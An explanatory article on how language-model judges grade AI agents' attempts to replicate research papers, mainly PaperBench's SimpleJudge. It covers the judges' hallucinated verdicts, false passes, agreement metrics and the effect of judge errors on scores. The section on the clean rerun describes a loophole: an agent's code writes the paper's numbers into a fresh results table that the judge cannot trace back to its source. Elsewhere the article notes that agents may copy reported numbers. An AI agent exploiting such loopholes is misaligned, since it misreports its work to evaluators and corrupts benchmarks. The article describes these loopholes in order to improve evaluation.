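# Language models as graders of research replication: how reliable they are, how they hallucinate support, and what reference artefacts add

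## What replication benchmarks measure and why models grade them

A research-replication benchmark tests whether an AI agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands, can recreate a published study's code, its results or both. The agent submits a code repository with any logs and outputs. On most of these benchmarks, a second language model grades the submission, so the score is of little use unless that model grades well.

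Published results are often hard to reproduce. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding et al., 2026) cites one long replication effort that succeeded on 162 of 255 papers without using the authors' code. An agent that could replicate papers would help researchers check each other's work. It could also do much of the engineering of research unaided, so *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025) offers its benchmark as a measure of model autonomy. Agents already produce research of their own, and outsiders often lack the means to check it. Of the 24 runnable systems surveyed in *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), 83% came with public code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to repeat a run.

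### Three kinds of task

Fields disagree about how "reproducing" a study differs from "replicating" it (Hans and Bilionis, *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, 2026). It is more useful to ask what the agent starts with and what it must deliver.

In the simplest case, the agent reruns a paper's original code. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) contains 270 tasks of this kind, built from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. The agent receives a paper's repository and must answer questions about the output, such as a model's test accuracy after the tenth pass through the data. There are three difficulty levels. The agent already has the output at the easiest level, while at the hardest it has a README file and must install the software and find the right command. The team ran every repository three times by hand and used the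 results to calculate the range in which a correct answer should fall. A short program checks whether the agent's answers are within that range, so the benchmark doesn't need a language model as a grader.

In 2024 the best agent solved 21% of the hardest tasks in CORE-Bench. In December 2025 the benchmark's developers reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that the agent had scored 78%, or 95% after they corrected the grading by hand. The grading program had marked correct work as wrong on eight tasks, in some cases because of tiny floating-point differences and in others because the agent had read an ambiguous question in a valid but unexpected way. Even a mechanical check makes mistakes, and these surfaced only when an agent became good enough to run into them. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports a top accuracy of 100% on a corrected version, with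 the next four agents tied at 97.4%. The benchmark contains only papers whose code was known to run, a selection bias that *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) counts among its main limitations.

A harder task is to rebuild the code from the paper. In *Paper2Code*, Seo, Baek and colleagues (2025) define this as mapping a paper to a repository that should faithfully implement its methods and experiments. They motivate the task by noting that only 19.5% of papers at leading machine-learning conferences in 2024 came with code. That figure is probably too low. Salunkhe and colleagues note that it misses code linked only in a paper's body or supplement. Their classifier, which checks both, found released code for 77% of 687 papers from a 2025 conference. Still, 13% of those papers had public data but no code, so anyone replicating them would have to rebuild the code.

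The full task is to rebuild the code and match the results. PaperBench sets this task. The agent works from the paper and may not use the authors' repository, and the graders run its code on a fresh machine before scoring it. Hans and Bilionis note that a paper may describe its method soundly and still leave out the sampled training sets, random seeds, preprocessing conventions and plotting rules. An agent has to guess these, and a wrong guess can change the final number even when the algorithm is the same.

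RECLAIM tests agents on papers that give them different amounts of material to start from. In each of its 100 tasks, the agent must reproduce one number from one paper within a tolerance. The strongest agent overall, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, succeeded on 41% of papers with released code, data and trained weights, 27% of those where it had to train the model itself, and 12% of those where it had to write the code. Muse Spark 1.2 did best on the papers without code, at 15%. Salunkhe and colleagues ran each of four agents only once per paper, so the exact rates are rough, but all four did worst where there was no code. Even the 41% is low compared with CORE-Bench's near-perfect scores. Differences between the agents explain some of the gap, but CORE-Bench also included only code that finished within 45 minutes and needed a fairly simple command.

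### Why tests, text overlap and experts fall short

Programmers normally check code with unit tests, each of which calls part of the program with a known input and compares the output with a known answer. He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Code to Courtroom*, a survey of language models as graders of software, note that writing a thorough set of tests and preparing the environment for them takes a lot of human effort. The problem is more basic for a repository built from scratch, because the agent chooses the files, function names and data formats, so a test written beforehand cannot specify which functions to call. Tests can also miss errors that their writers did not foresee. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found a few functions that were wrong but passed their tests.

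Text-overlap scores can be computed without running the code. BLEU, which was developed for machine translation, counts the word sequences that a candidate shares with a reference text, and CodeBLEU adapts the idea to code. Neither works well for a whole repository. In Paper2Code's benchmark, the authors' repositories average about 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) in 28 files, while those generated by Paper2Code's own system average about 14,000 tokens in seven. Much of that difference may be style and packaging, but it would still lower an overlap score, whereas a one-line error in the central equation would barely change the score.

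Graders need to check the code as well as the final numbers, because an agent can copy a number out of the paper or reach it by a method other than the one described. Salunkhe and colleagues give a score of zero to any run whose reported number merely repeats the paper's. Comparing only the results would also give no credit to an agent that built nine tenths of a study correctly and made one mistake at the end.

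Experts can see all of this, but they are slow. Starace and colleagues found that grading one attempt by hand took tens of hours. Even at the 12 hours assumed in their cost estimate, grading the 646 runs behind their results would have taken about 7,750 hours, close to four years of one person's working time. Human grading is more feasible when the question is narrower. Three people scored all 396 RECLAIM runs that got started, with one grader per run and a single target number to check in each. Human grading is hard to arrange when a benchmark needs a verdict on every component of every paper, so a language model does it instead.

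### The terms, on an invented example

A judge is a language model, with its prompt and the program around it, that grades a submission. He and colleagues write it as a function:

E(T, C, X, R) → (Y, E, F)

T is the type of evaluation (scoring one item, comparing two, or ranking several), C is the criteria, X is the item to be judged, and R is an optional reference. The outputs are a result Y and, if wanted, an explanation E and feedback F. E also stands for the judge in the formula. In replication, X is the submission and C is usually a rubric, which is a list or tree of requirements. Each requirement that the judge grades on its own is a criterion.

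Suppose, as an invented example, that a paper trains an image classifier on a loss with two terms. The loss is the quantity that training pushes down. Its first term penalises wrong labels. Its second, the consistency term, penalises the model when its prediction changes after a slight alteration of the image, and a weight sets how much this counts. An agent rebuilds the paper and writes:

```python
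def loss(pred, pred_altered, label, weight):
    classification = cross_entropy(pred, label)
    consistency = 0.0
    return classification + weight * consistency
```

The code names both terms but computes only one. It runs without errors, the classifier trains, and the accuracy may look respectable. However, it lacks code faithfulness, the degree to which code implements what the paper describes, whether or not it runs.

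Real mismatches can be harder to see. *Dude* (2026), which presents a system for finding discrepancies between papers and code, describes a paper that defines certain parameters as the outputs of an ordinary neural network, so they can take any value. The code passes them through a sigmoid, which restricts them to values between 0 and 1. The system missed this mismatch because no single line of code contradicts a sentence in the paper, and finding it requires working out how the sigmoid changes the range. Unfaithful code can also fail to reproduce a paper's results. When annotators ran five of the repositories from Seo and colleagues, four at least partly reproduced the reported results, and one failed because of how it built the loss function.

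A judge might grade the invented submission on the criterion "the consistency term is computed and added to the loss" and answer, "Met. The function compares the predictions for the original and the altered image and adds the weighted difference." The submission contains no such comparison. This explanation is an evaluator hallucination, a statement by the judge about the submission that the submission does not support. *HalluJudge* (2026) uses a similar definition for code review, where a model's comment counts as hallucinated if it is "ungrounded in the actual code". The verdict is a false pass because it marks an unmet criterion as met. The opposite error is a false fail.

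A false pass and a hallucination often occur together, but either can occur alone. A judge might correctly write that a function returns a weighted sum of two terms, but pass the criterion because it never checked what the second term contains. A hallucination can also cause a false fail. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* classified the mistakes judges made on single Java and Python functions. When judges rejected correct functions, the most common cause was hallucination (33%). In these cases, they complained about statements that were not in the code, or about missing requirements that the code did implement. When they accepted wrong functions, the most common cause was a missed bug (37%). The functions were short, so these proportions may not hold for whole repositories.

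### From no reference to the authors' code

The optional R in the formula separates two ways of grading. In reference-free grading, the judge receives the paper and the submission but no other material showing what a correct answer looks like. In reference-based grading, it also receives a reference artefact, which shows a correct answer and was made independently of the submission. This is usually the authors' repository. Seo and colleagues use both methods, reserving reference-based grading for papers whose authors released a repository.

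An author-approved rubric, such as PaperBench has for each paper, gives the judge more help than the paper alone but less than the authors' repository. It lists what must be present without showing a correct implementation. In the invented example, a criterion for the consistency term directs the judge to the right place, which it might have missed with only the paper, but the judge still has to work out what a correct term looks like in code. In the authors' repository, it would find a line that subtracts one set of predictions from the other, which it could compare with the `0.0`. For some papers, Starace and colleagues supplement the rubric with notes, visible only to the judge, that give reference information for grading.

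Known results, such as those from CORE-Bench's three manual runs and RECLAIM's target numbers, are another kind of reference artefact. They show the results of a correct study but not the steps that lead to them. An expert's record of an earlier replication shows more of those steps. *ReplicatorBench* (2026), which covers the social and behavioural sciences, links each stage of its tasks to replications by human experts, with a preregistered plan and a final report. Such records are scarce, as *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* points out, and this keeps benchmarks built on them small.

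### How to measure a judge against an expert

Researchers test a judge by having an expert grade the same criteria and comparing the results. Here are ten verdicts on the invented submission.

| Criterion | Expert | Judge | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data split follows the paper | met | met | agree |
| Images altered as described | met | met | agree |
| Classification term computed | met | met | agree |
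| Consistency term computed | unmet | met | false pass |
| Weight set to the paper's value | met | met | agree |
| Learning rate lowered during training | met | unmet | false fail |
| Training repeated with five seeds | unmet | met | false pass |
| Accuracy measured on the test set | met | met | agree |
| Comparison with an older method run | unmet | unmet | agree |
| Reported accuracy reached | unmet | unmet | agree |

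The judge and the expert agree on seven of ten, a raw agreement of 70%. Precision is the share of the judge's passes that the expert also passes, which is five of seven, or 0.71. Recall is the share of the expert's passes that the judge also passes, which is five of six, or 0.83. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It is 0.77 here and falls quickly if either precision or recall is low.

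These figures depend on which answer counts as positive. If the aim is to catch missing components, "unmet" is the positive answer. The judge finds two of the four unmet components, so recall is 0.50 and F1 drops to 0.57 on the same ten verdicts. This second calculation is more informative for anyone worried about false passes, and a published F1 means little unless the reader knows which calculation produced it.

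Raw agreement can also mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. RECLAIM's judge confirmed 73 of 400 attempts. If the true share is close to that, a judge that failed every attempt without opening a file would be right more than 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. In the table, the expert passes 60% of the criteria and the judge 70%, so two graders who passed criteria at random at those rates would agree on 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of them. The raw agreement of 70% therefore gives a kappa of only (0.70 − 0.54) ÷ (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35.

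It helps when a study reports several of these measures together, as *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) does for a judge that labels hallucinated code. On 138 responses, the judge had 94% raw agreement with human labels, a kappa of 0.91, and 89% precision and 93% recall on the hallucinations. The labellers first worked without seeing the judge's answers but then re-examined every disagreement, which may have raised the figures somewhat. Agreement fell to 67% on the kind of behaviour each hallucination showed.

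Rank correlation measures how closely two graders' scores for whole submissions agree on their order, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. If an expert ranks three submissions A, B, C and the judge ranks them A, C, B, Spearman's rank correlation is 0.5. The measure suits a benchmark used to determine which agent is better. But a judge that gave every submission the expert's score plus the same number of undeserved points would still get a 1, so a high rank correlation is no evidence that the judge has detected what is missing from the code.

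## How PaperBench's judge grades a submission

OpenAI released PaperBench in April 2025, and Starace and colleagues published it at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. It uses 20 papers from the conference's 2024 edition, each with a tree-shaped rubric. The top of the tree represents the whole replication, each branch represents a part of it, and each leaf is a criterion that the judge marks as pass or fail. Two engineers drafted each rubric and revised it with one of the paper's authors. They split requirements until they estimated that an expert who knew the paper could check each one in under 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 criteria in total, from 69 to 1,963 per rubric.

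This section explains the judge, which its developers named SimpleJudge, by following how it grades one criterion. The criterion comes from a paper on reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a program learns from numerical rewards. The paper's method includes an encoder, a network that takes these rewards as input. To meet the criterion, the code must prepare each reward by rescaling it to between 0 and 1, multiplying by 32 and rounding down, which sorts the rewards into bins. If rewards run from −1 to 1, a reward of 0.7 rescales to 0.85 and goes into bin 27.

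Suppose that an agent submits an encoder in `encoder.py`, which calls this invented function in a second file, `helpers.py`:

```python
def bin_reward(reward, bins=32):
    clipped = min(max(reward, 0.0), 1.0)
    return min(int(clipped * bins), bins - 1)
```

The code runs but doesn't meet the criterion, because the function cuts rewards off at 0 and 1 instead of rescaling them. The reward of 0.7 falls in bin 22, and every negative reward falls in bin 0.

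### Three types of criterion

The binning criterion is a Code Development criterion, so the judge must decide whether the source code correctly implements what the criterion describes. An Execution criterion concerns what happened when the submission ran, such as whether it evaluated a method on every dataset in one of the paper's tables. A Result Match criterion concerns the outcome, such as whether removing one component lowered the average score as it did in the paper.

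Result Match criteria alone would be enough to judge whether the agent had replicated the paper, but Starace and colleagues added Code Development and Execution criteria to give partial credit. They also considered grading only the code, since correct code would produce the right results, but decided that nobody can fully verify code without running it. The finished rubrics contain 3,674 Code Development criteria (44%), 4,076 Execution criteria (49%) and 566 Result Match criteria (7%). A single paper accounts for 1,815 of the Execution criteria.

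The type of a criterion determines which files the judge can see.

| Material | Code Development | Execution | Result Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| README and other documentation | yes | yes | yes |
| Source code | yes | yes | no |
| Script that runs the experiments | yes | yes | yes |
| Log of the run | no | yes | yes |
| Files produced by the run | no | no | yes |

The agent writes the README listed in the first row and is instructed to describe in it what it achieved. For every type of criterion, the judge therefore sees the agent's own account of its work, including any claim that the rewards are binned as in the paper.

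### The clean rerun

Every submission must include a script named `reproduce.sh` that runs all of its experiments. After the agent finishes, the graders copy the submission to a fresh machine with one graphics processor (GPU) and run the script. This produces a log, `reproduce.log`, and any results files the code writes. Because Result Match verdicts are based on this second run, an agent gains nothing by typing the paper's numbers into a results file during its session.

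The rerun can also lose genuine evidence. The graders delete any file that the agent didn't commit to its repository. If the agent trained a model successfully but left that training out of the script, the results don't count. A submission without the script scores zero on all Execution and Result Match criteria, however good its code. The 12-hour limit was ample in the original experiments, where the agents' scripts took 5.5 minutes on average. That is very short for a machine-learning paper's experiments and suggests that most agents had little to run.

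The protection against copied numbers is incomplete too. A Python file could write the paper's accuracy into a new table during the rerun, giving the table a fresh timestamp. For a Result Match criterion, the judge would receive the table, the log and `reproduce.sh`, but not the Python file. It might detect the copied number when grading a related Code Development criterion, but that would be a separate verdict. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such loopholes and suggest testing the judge on submissions designed to deceive it.

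The rerun makes no difference to the binning criterion, because the judge sees neither the log nor the outputs. It has to find the mistake by reading the code.

### Choosing the files

SimpleJudge has to fit a submission's code into the model's prompt. For Code Development and Execution criteria, it keeps source code, documentation and configuration files, and drops folders unrelated to the source, such as those that hold installed packages. If the remaining files fit into the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) with 10,000 tokens to spare, the model receives all of them.

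When a submission is too long for the model to read in full, as many are, the model first ranks the files by their relevance to the criterion. For this it receives the paper, the addendum of clarifications, the criterion and a list of file names, but not the files' contents. A file called `encoder.py` will probably rank near the top for a criterion about an encoder. A file called `helpers.py` might contain the calculation in question, but its name doesn't show this, so in a large submission it could be left out.

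The paper gives two accounts of how many files the judge receives. In the main text, it receives only the ten highest-ranked files. The appendix on the judge also mentions a top ten, but then describes adding files in order of rank until the context window is full. The ranking prompt printed in the paper has an optional place for a maximum number of files, so it is compatible with either account. The main text and appendix also differ on how much of the rubric the judge sees. In the main text it sees the full rubric, but in the appendix it sees only the ancestors of the criterion being graded and the siblings that come before it. The printed grading prompt supports the appendix, because it introduces the extra criteria as "some of the preceding criteria".

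The file limit affects the verdicts more. With a cap of ten, the judge could miss most of the code in a submission split into many small files, even when the context window has room for more. The benchmark's code is public in *Frontier Evals*, OpenAI's repository of tests for advanced models. It would help if anyone who publishes a PaperBench score stated which limit their version applied.

Result Match criteria use a different filter. SimpleJudge keeps documentation and text files that are likely to contain tables, such as CSV and JSON files, if they changed after `reproduce.sh` started. This correctly removes results left over from the agent's own session, but it also removes plots saved as images. If an agent draws the right curve but never saves the numbers behind it, the log may be the only evidence the judge sees.

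### The prompt and the verdict

The grading prompt contains the paper as text, the addendum, the selected files, `reproduce.sh`, the log where the criterion type allows it, the preceding criteria and finally the criterion itself. The judge's instructions are to treat the paper as the ground truth and to answer in three parts:

1. It describes what a correct solution would look like, based on the paper.
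2. It compares the submission's files with that description, naming each file it discusses.
3. It gives a score of 1 or 0 and explains why.

For the binning criterion, a good first part would describe the rescaling, multiplication and rounding. It would also need some judgement, because the criterion taken literally sends the highest possible reward to bin 32, which would be a 33rd bin since the bins start at 0. The last line of the invented function prevents this, and a sensible grader would accept it. A good second part would quote the line that clips the reward and point out that clipping is not rescaling. The three-part format encourages the judge to settle on a standard before it discusses the code. But the code is already in the prompt when the judge writes the first part, so a plausible submission can still influence the standard.

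PaperBench instructs the judge to describe only what the submission contains. This directly targets hallucination by the judge, but no later step checks whether the judge followed the instruction.

Another instruction conflicts with the filtering. The prompt states that the judge has received all the files and logs from the attempt and should treat anything missing as a failure by the agent. The first part is false when the ranking step has removed files. Suppose it removed `helpers.py`. The judge sees `encoder.py` call `bin_reward` with 32 bins but can't see the function itself. If it follows the instruction, it fails the criterion. That verdict is right only because the function happens to be wrong, and a correct function would get a false fail. If the judge instead assumes from the name that the function does what the paper describes, the result is a false pass, and its explanation may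 well describe rescaling that no file contains.

The judge must always give a score, but it may express doubts in its discussion. A second model, GPT-4o, then reads the response and extracts the score, a short summary of the reasoning and a flag showing whether the response contained a valid score. The extracted score doesn't show how confident the judge was. Someone who checks only GPT-4o's summary may miss both the judge's doubts and the file names. Grading the same submission again can also give different verdicts, because the judge's answers vary from run to run.

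### From verdicts to a score

Once every criterion has a 1 or a 0, the program works up the tree. A parent's score is the weighted mean of its children's scores:

S(parent) = (w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + … + wₙSₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

The rubric's writers set each weight by hand, based on the requirement's importance relative to its siblings, regardless of how hard it is to implement. The score at the top of the tree is the submission's Replication Score. A benchmark result is the average of these scores over the 20 papers, so the paper with 69 criteria counts as much as the one with 1,963.

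A single false pass can have a large effect if its criterion has a large weight. Suppose the judge's only mistake is the false pass in the earlier example, where the image classifier's consistency term was always zero. The weights are in brackets.

| Branch | Criterion | Expert | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training code (3) | Consistency term computed (4) | 0 | 1 |
| Training code (3) | Classification term computed (1) | 1 | 1 |
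| Training code (3) | Learning rate lowered during training (1) | 1 | 1 |
| Experiments (2) | Accuracy measured on the test set (1) | 1 | 1 |
| Experiments (2) | Training repeated with five seeds (1) | 0 | 0 |
| Results (1) | Reported accuracy reached (1) | 0 | 0 |

The expert's verdicts give the training code a score of (4 × 0 + 1 + 1) ÷ 6, or one third, the experiments one half, and the results zero. The total is (3 × ⅓ + 2 × ½ + 1 × 0) ÷ 6, or 33%. The judge agreed with the expert on five of the six criteria, but its one false pass raises the training code's score to 1 and the total to (3 × 1 + 2 × ½ + 1 × 0) ÷ 6, or 67%, which is double the expert's total.

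A criterion's influence on the score is the product of its share of the weight at each level. For the consistency term, this is 4/6 × 3/6, or a third of the total. The learning-rate criterion is in the same branch but contributes only 1/6 × 3/6, or about 8% of the total. Most criteria in a real rubric have much less influence than either, because there are hundreds of them. Still, working out how far the score is off requires the weights of the criteria the judge got wrong as well as the number of errors.

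The tree also doesn't reconcile contradictory verdicts. Later criteria in a branch generally depend on earlier ones, but the rubric doesn't record these dependencies, and the judge grades each criterion on its own. If the classifier had reached the reported accuracy without its consistency term, the submission could have earned full marks for the result even if the judge had correctly marked the term as missing. Starace and colleagues suggest adding an explicit dependency graph to future rubrics.

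### What the judge has to compare the code with

Besides the author-approved rubric, SimpleJudge uses an addendum as a second reference artefact, which the agent also receives. The addendum contains the authors' clarifications and lists what is out of scope. If a paper has notes that only the judge may see, they go in the same place in the prompt as the addendum.

How much the rubric helps the judge depends on how specifically each criterion is worded. The binning criterion spells out the arithmetic, so the judge could almost grade it without the paper. A neighbouring criterion requires only that the implementation consist of an encoder-decoder network and a policy (the part that chooses actions) conditioned on the encoding, so the judge has to work out from the paper what a correct network and policy would look like. Starace and colleagues also note that other ways of breaking the same papers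 into criteria would have been just as valid.

The judge's documented prompt does not include the authors' repository. The agents are also barred from using it, because each paper has a list of banned websites that covers the authors' code and any other replication found online. A simple program searches the agents' logs for those addresses, and a person reviews what it finds. In the original experiments, 10 runs were disqualified this way. The ban keeps the task a test of building from scratch, and showing the repository to the judge would not change that. A better reason for caution is that these repositories are often incomplete or contain bugs.

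### What grading costs, and two ways to pay less

Grading one submission with o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from January 2025, cost about $66 and used around 50 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens. Papers had an average of 416 criteria, so each verdict took roughly 120,000 input tokens, because the prompt includes the paper and the selected files every time. Using o1, a larger model, as the judge cost $830 per submission. Starace and colleagues put 12 hours of an expert's time at $1,200. A 12-hour replication attempt by an o1 agent cost about $400 per paper, so grading with o3-mini was a fairly small part of the total cost.

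A reduced version of the benchmark, PaperBench Code-Dev, cuts the cost of grading to about $10. It skips the rerun and grades only the Code Development criteria, so neither the agent nor the graders need a GPU. Its scores are a poor guide to performance on the full benchmark. For o1, the only agent for which Starace and colleagues report the comparison, the two scores had a correlation of 0.48, so a linear prediction from the Code-Dev score would account for about 23% of the variation in the full score. They recommend Code-Dev only as a noisy first indication.

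The weak correlation is unsurprising because so many submissions contain code that doesn't run properly or never produces the paper's results. A Code-Dev score depends entirely on verdicts like the one on the binning function, which the judge reaches by reading the code and can't check against a log or an output.

The other way to save money is to prune the rubric. Below a chosen depth, the program merges all the criteria of a branch into one long requirement, and the judge gives the whole branch a single score between 0 and 1. Pruning at the third level reduced the cost tenfold, which would bring the average to about $7. That is less than Code-Dev costs, and it still covers all three types of criterion. Starace and colleagues present a test on one submission, graded three times at each depth, in which the total score stayed close to the one from full grading. However, they report unsatisfactory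 results in other cases.

Pruning also makes errors harder to trace. In the full rubric, the missing consistency term gets its own verdict, which a person can look up and dispute. In a pruned rubric, it might be one of twenty requirements behind a score of 0.8. Even if that score is about right, nobody can tell from it whether the judge noticed the missing term.

### The scores and the judge behind them

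The agents in the original experiments are now outdated. In the main comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest at 21.0%, and o1 scored 13.2%. A different set-up that stopped agents from finishing early raised o1's score to 24.4%. On three of the papers, o1 scored 26.6%, while machine learning PhDs and PhD students scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, counting the best of their three attempts at each paper.

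Agents earned nearly all their credit on the Code Development criteria, for which the judge sees no evidence from the rerun. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 35.4% on Code Development, 1.8% on Execution and 0.7% on Result Match. In its better set-up, o1 scored 43.3%, 4.5% and 0.0%. Even the human attempts scored 72.4% on Code Development and only 8.9% on Result Match. If the judge gave too much credit to code that only looked right, the headline scores were inflated too, because few points came from working experiments.

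Scores are comparable only if the same judge produced them. Inspect Evals, an open library of AI tests from the UK government, has its own re-implementation of PaperBench. The re-implementation is still marked as work in progress, and its latest listed change is from December 2025. Its example command uses the same January 2025 version of o3-mini as the original, and its documentation recommends using one judge for all the agents being compared. It accepts only OpenAI models as judges because of the way it counts tokens. By default, it uses a dummy judge that gives every criterion a zero.

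Keeping the judge fixed has a drawback, because Starace and colleagues expect judges to improve and make the benchmark's scores more reliable. But a new judge may be stricter or more lenient than the old one, so an agent's score could change even if the agent hasn't. Grading the old submissions again would fix this. For one agent with three attempts at each of the 20 papers, that would cost about $4,000, at $66 a submission.

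## How often the judges agree with experts

To test SimpleJudge's accuracy, Starace and colleagues built a second benchmark, JudgeEval, which scores judges instead of agents. It contains partial replications of five papers, four from PaperBench and one from a small development set. Some are new code, and others are modified versions of the authors' repositories. People graded each replication on each criterion in the paper's rubric, and JudgeEval treats their grades as correct. Each paper counts equally in a judge's average, however long its rubric is.

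The table shows F1 scores for five models in the role of SimpleJudge, and for a judge that answers at random.

| Judge | All criteria | Code Development | Execution | Result Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| o1-mini (high effort) | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
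| o1 (high effort) | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

Starace and colleagues chose o3-mini as PaperBench's standard judge because it scored 0.83, within 0.01 of o1, at less than a tenth of the cost. Its precision, recall and accuracy were also 0.83. GPT-4o scored lower and cost almost twice as much as o3-mini, at $120 per submission.

All the models did best on Result Match criteria, and all but the smallest did worst on Code Development. This makes sense, because comparing a number or trend in the output with one in the paper is usually easier than working out what a program does from its source code alone. Starace and colleagues consider o3-mini's 0.72 on Code Development acceptable, but the judge is least accurate there, where agents earned most of their points.

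### What five papers can support

The five rubrics contain hundreds of criteria, but these are not independent tests. Criteria for the same submission concern the same files, so a judge that misreads one important function may get a whole group of verdicts wrong. It is therefore safer to treat the sample size as five. If a judge's F1 scores on the five papers had a standard deviation of 0.08, for example, the 95% confidence interval for its average would extend about 0.10 in each direction. The published results don't include an interval.

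JudgeEval covers few papers, but it can show that o3-mini is much better than guessing. It also gives reasonable evidence that o3-mini is better than GPT-4o, since both graded the same submissions. It can't show whether o1 is better than o3-mini, and Starace and colleagues say that o1's small lead on Code Development and Execution may be noise.

The scores for each type of criterion are even less certain. One of the five papers, on the reinforcement-learning method RICE, has only 13 Result Match criteria, so changing a single verdict on one submission would move the judge's accuracy on those criteria by almost 8 percentage points. The 0.94 for Result Match probably means that these criteria are easier to judge, but the exact figure deserves little weight.

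It's also unclear how well the results carry over to agents' submissions. A repository that started as the authors' code may contain different mistakes from one that an agent wrote from scratch. An agent might write many plausible functions but leave out the central calculation, and five papers are too few to show how often the judge would detect this.

Finally, the comparison assumes that the human graders were always right. Starace and colleagues show human grading as ideal when they plot the judges' performance against cost. Some of the judges' apparent errors could be mistakes by the human graders, and other studies suggest that graders disagree often enough for this to matter.

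### How newer judges do on related tests

The models in the table are from 2024 and January 2025. A search of one large preprint server found no JudgeEval scores for newer models, though results may exist elsewhere. Newer models have scores on similar tests.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 models as judges on 2,458 criteria with human labels. For 843 of these, the judge read the record of a coding agent's session, about 49,000 tokens on average, and decided whether the agent had met one criterion. The other criteria applied to research reports, which averaged about 7,000 tokens. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on met criteria and on unmet ones, so guessing gives 50%.

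GPT-5.4 was the top model on the coding sessions, scoring 89.4% against the human annotators' 90.5%. On the research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 94.7% and the humans 94.5%. The human figures are somewhat inflated, because where the two groups of annotators agreed, their shared answer was counted as correct. They agreed on 90.4% of criteria and rechecked the rest. Even so, the best models seem close to the reliability of a single trained annotator on this kind of task.

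The choice of model still matters a lot, and so does the type of criterion. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, scored only 72.3% on the coding sessions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 86.0% on criteria about the requested outcome but 72.1% on criteria about the agent's use of tools, where the evidence may be scattered across the whole session.

These results probably overstate how well the same models would grade replications. The coding criteria concern how an agent behaved and whether it completed a software task, so the judge doesn't have to compare code with a scientific paper. Peng and colleagues also removed about 6% of the original criteria because they were ambiguous or impossible to verify, whereas a benchmark's own judge has to grade every criterion in the rubric.

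*Idea2Plan* (2025) is closer in subject, since its judges grade research plans based on published papers. Its judge test, also named JudgeEval, is a separate dataset of 30 plans. GPT-5 scored an F1 of 0.937 against the human labels. Two people who independently graded the same plans agreed on 88.4% of the questions, with a kappa of 0.768. All the judges made more false passes than false fails. A plan is much shorter than a repository and describes its method in prose, so the high F1 does not guarantee similar accuracy on code.

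Some newer judges can run commands and search for evidence instead of reading only what is in their prompt. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of these judges, compares five of them on three benchmarks and finds uneven gains. The benchmarks focus on preferences between answers. The survey recommends separate tests of how reliably a judge finds evidence, a skill that grading a replication depends on heavily.

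### What judge errors do to a score

Errors don't simply cancel out when a benchmark averages many verdicts. Let p be the true share of criteria that a submission meets. Let t be the judge's sensitivity, the share of met criteria that it passes, and let f be its false-pass rate, the share of unmet criteria that it passes. The observed pass rate q is then:

q = pt + (1 − p)f

The first term is the credit that the submission deserves and receives, and the second is the credit it receives by mistake. If t and f are known, rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

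p = (q − f) ÷ (t − f)

The two illustrations here give every criterion equal weight. In the first, the judge passes 83% of met criteria (t = 0.83) and 17% of unmet ones (f = 0.17). A submission that meets 20% of its criteria gets an observed rate of 0.20 × 0.83 + 0.80 × 0.17, or about 0.30. One that meets 80% gets 0.80 × 0.83 + 0.20 × 0.17, or about 0.70. False passes outnumber false fails in the weak submission because most of its criteria are unmet, and the reverse holds for the strong one. The weak submission therefore gains about ten points, the strong one loses about ten, and the true gap of 60 points shrinks to about 40.

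o3-mini's accuracy on JudgeEval was 0.83, but these rates aren't enough to correct real PaperBench scores. Starace and colleagues don't publish a false-pass rate, and calculating one from precision and recall also requires the share of criteria that were met. If "met" is the positive answer and precision and recall are both 0.83, the false-pass rate is 0.17 when half the criteria are met, 0.04 when a fifth are met, and 0.40 when 70% are met.

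The scores also show that the false-pass rate of 0.17 can't apply to every agent. A judge with that rate would give an empty repository 17%, but o3-mini scored only 5.1% on Code Development as the agent. Ignoring the weights, the judge therefore can't have passed much more than 5% of the unmet criteria in o3-mini's submissions. Applying the correction to o1's overall score of 13.2% would give an estimated true score of about −6%.

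A likely reason is that the false-pass rate depends on what the agent submits. An agent that stops early leaves few files that a judge could mistake for a correct implementation, while one that fills a repository with well-named but wrong functions leaves far more.

In the second illustration, the judge's sensitivity is 0.85 for both agents, but its false-pass rate is higher for agent B, which could change how the agents rank.

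| Agent | True pass rate | False-pass rate | Observed pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.325 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.400 |

Agent A did more of the work, but B gets the higher score. Correcting both scores with the error rates measured on A's submissions would give A its true rate of 0.30 but still put B ahead, at (0.40 − 0.10) ÷ (0.85 − 0.10), or 0.40. To correct B's score, the graders would need to know how often the judge gives false passes on B's code.

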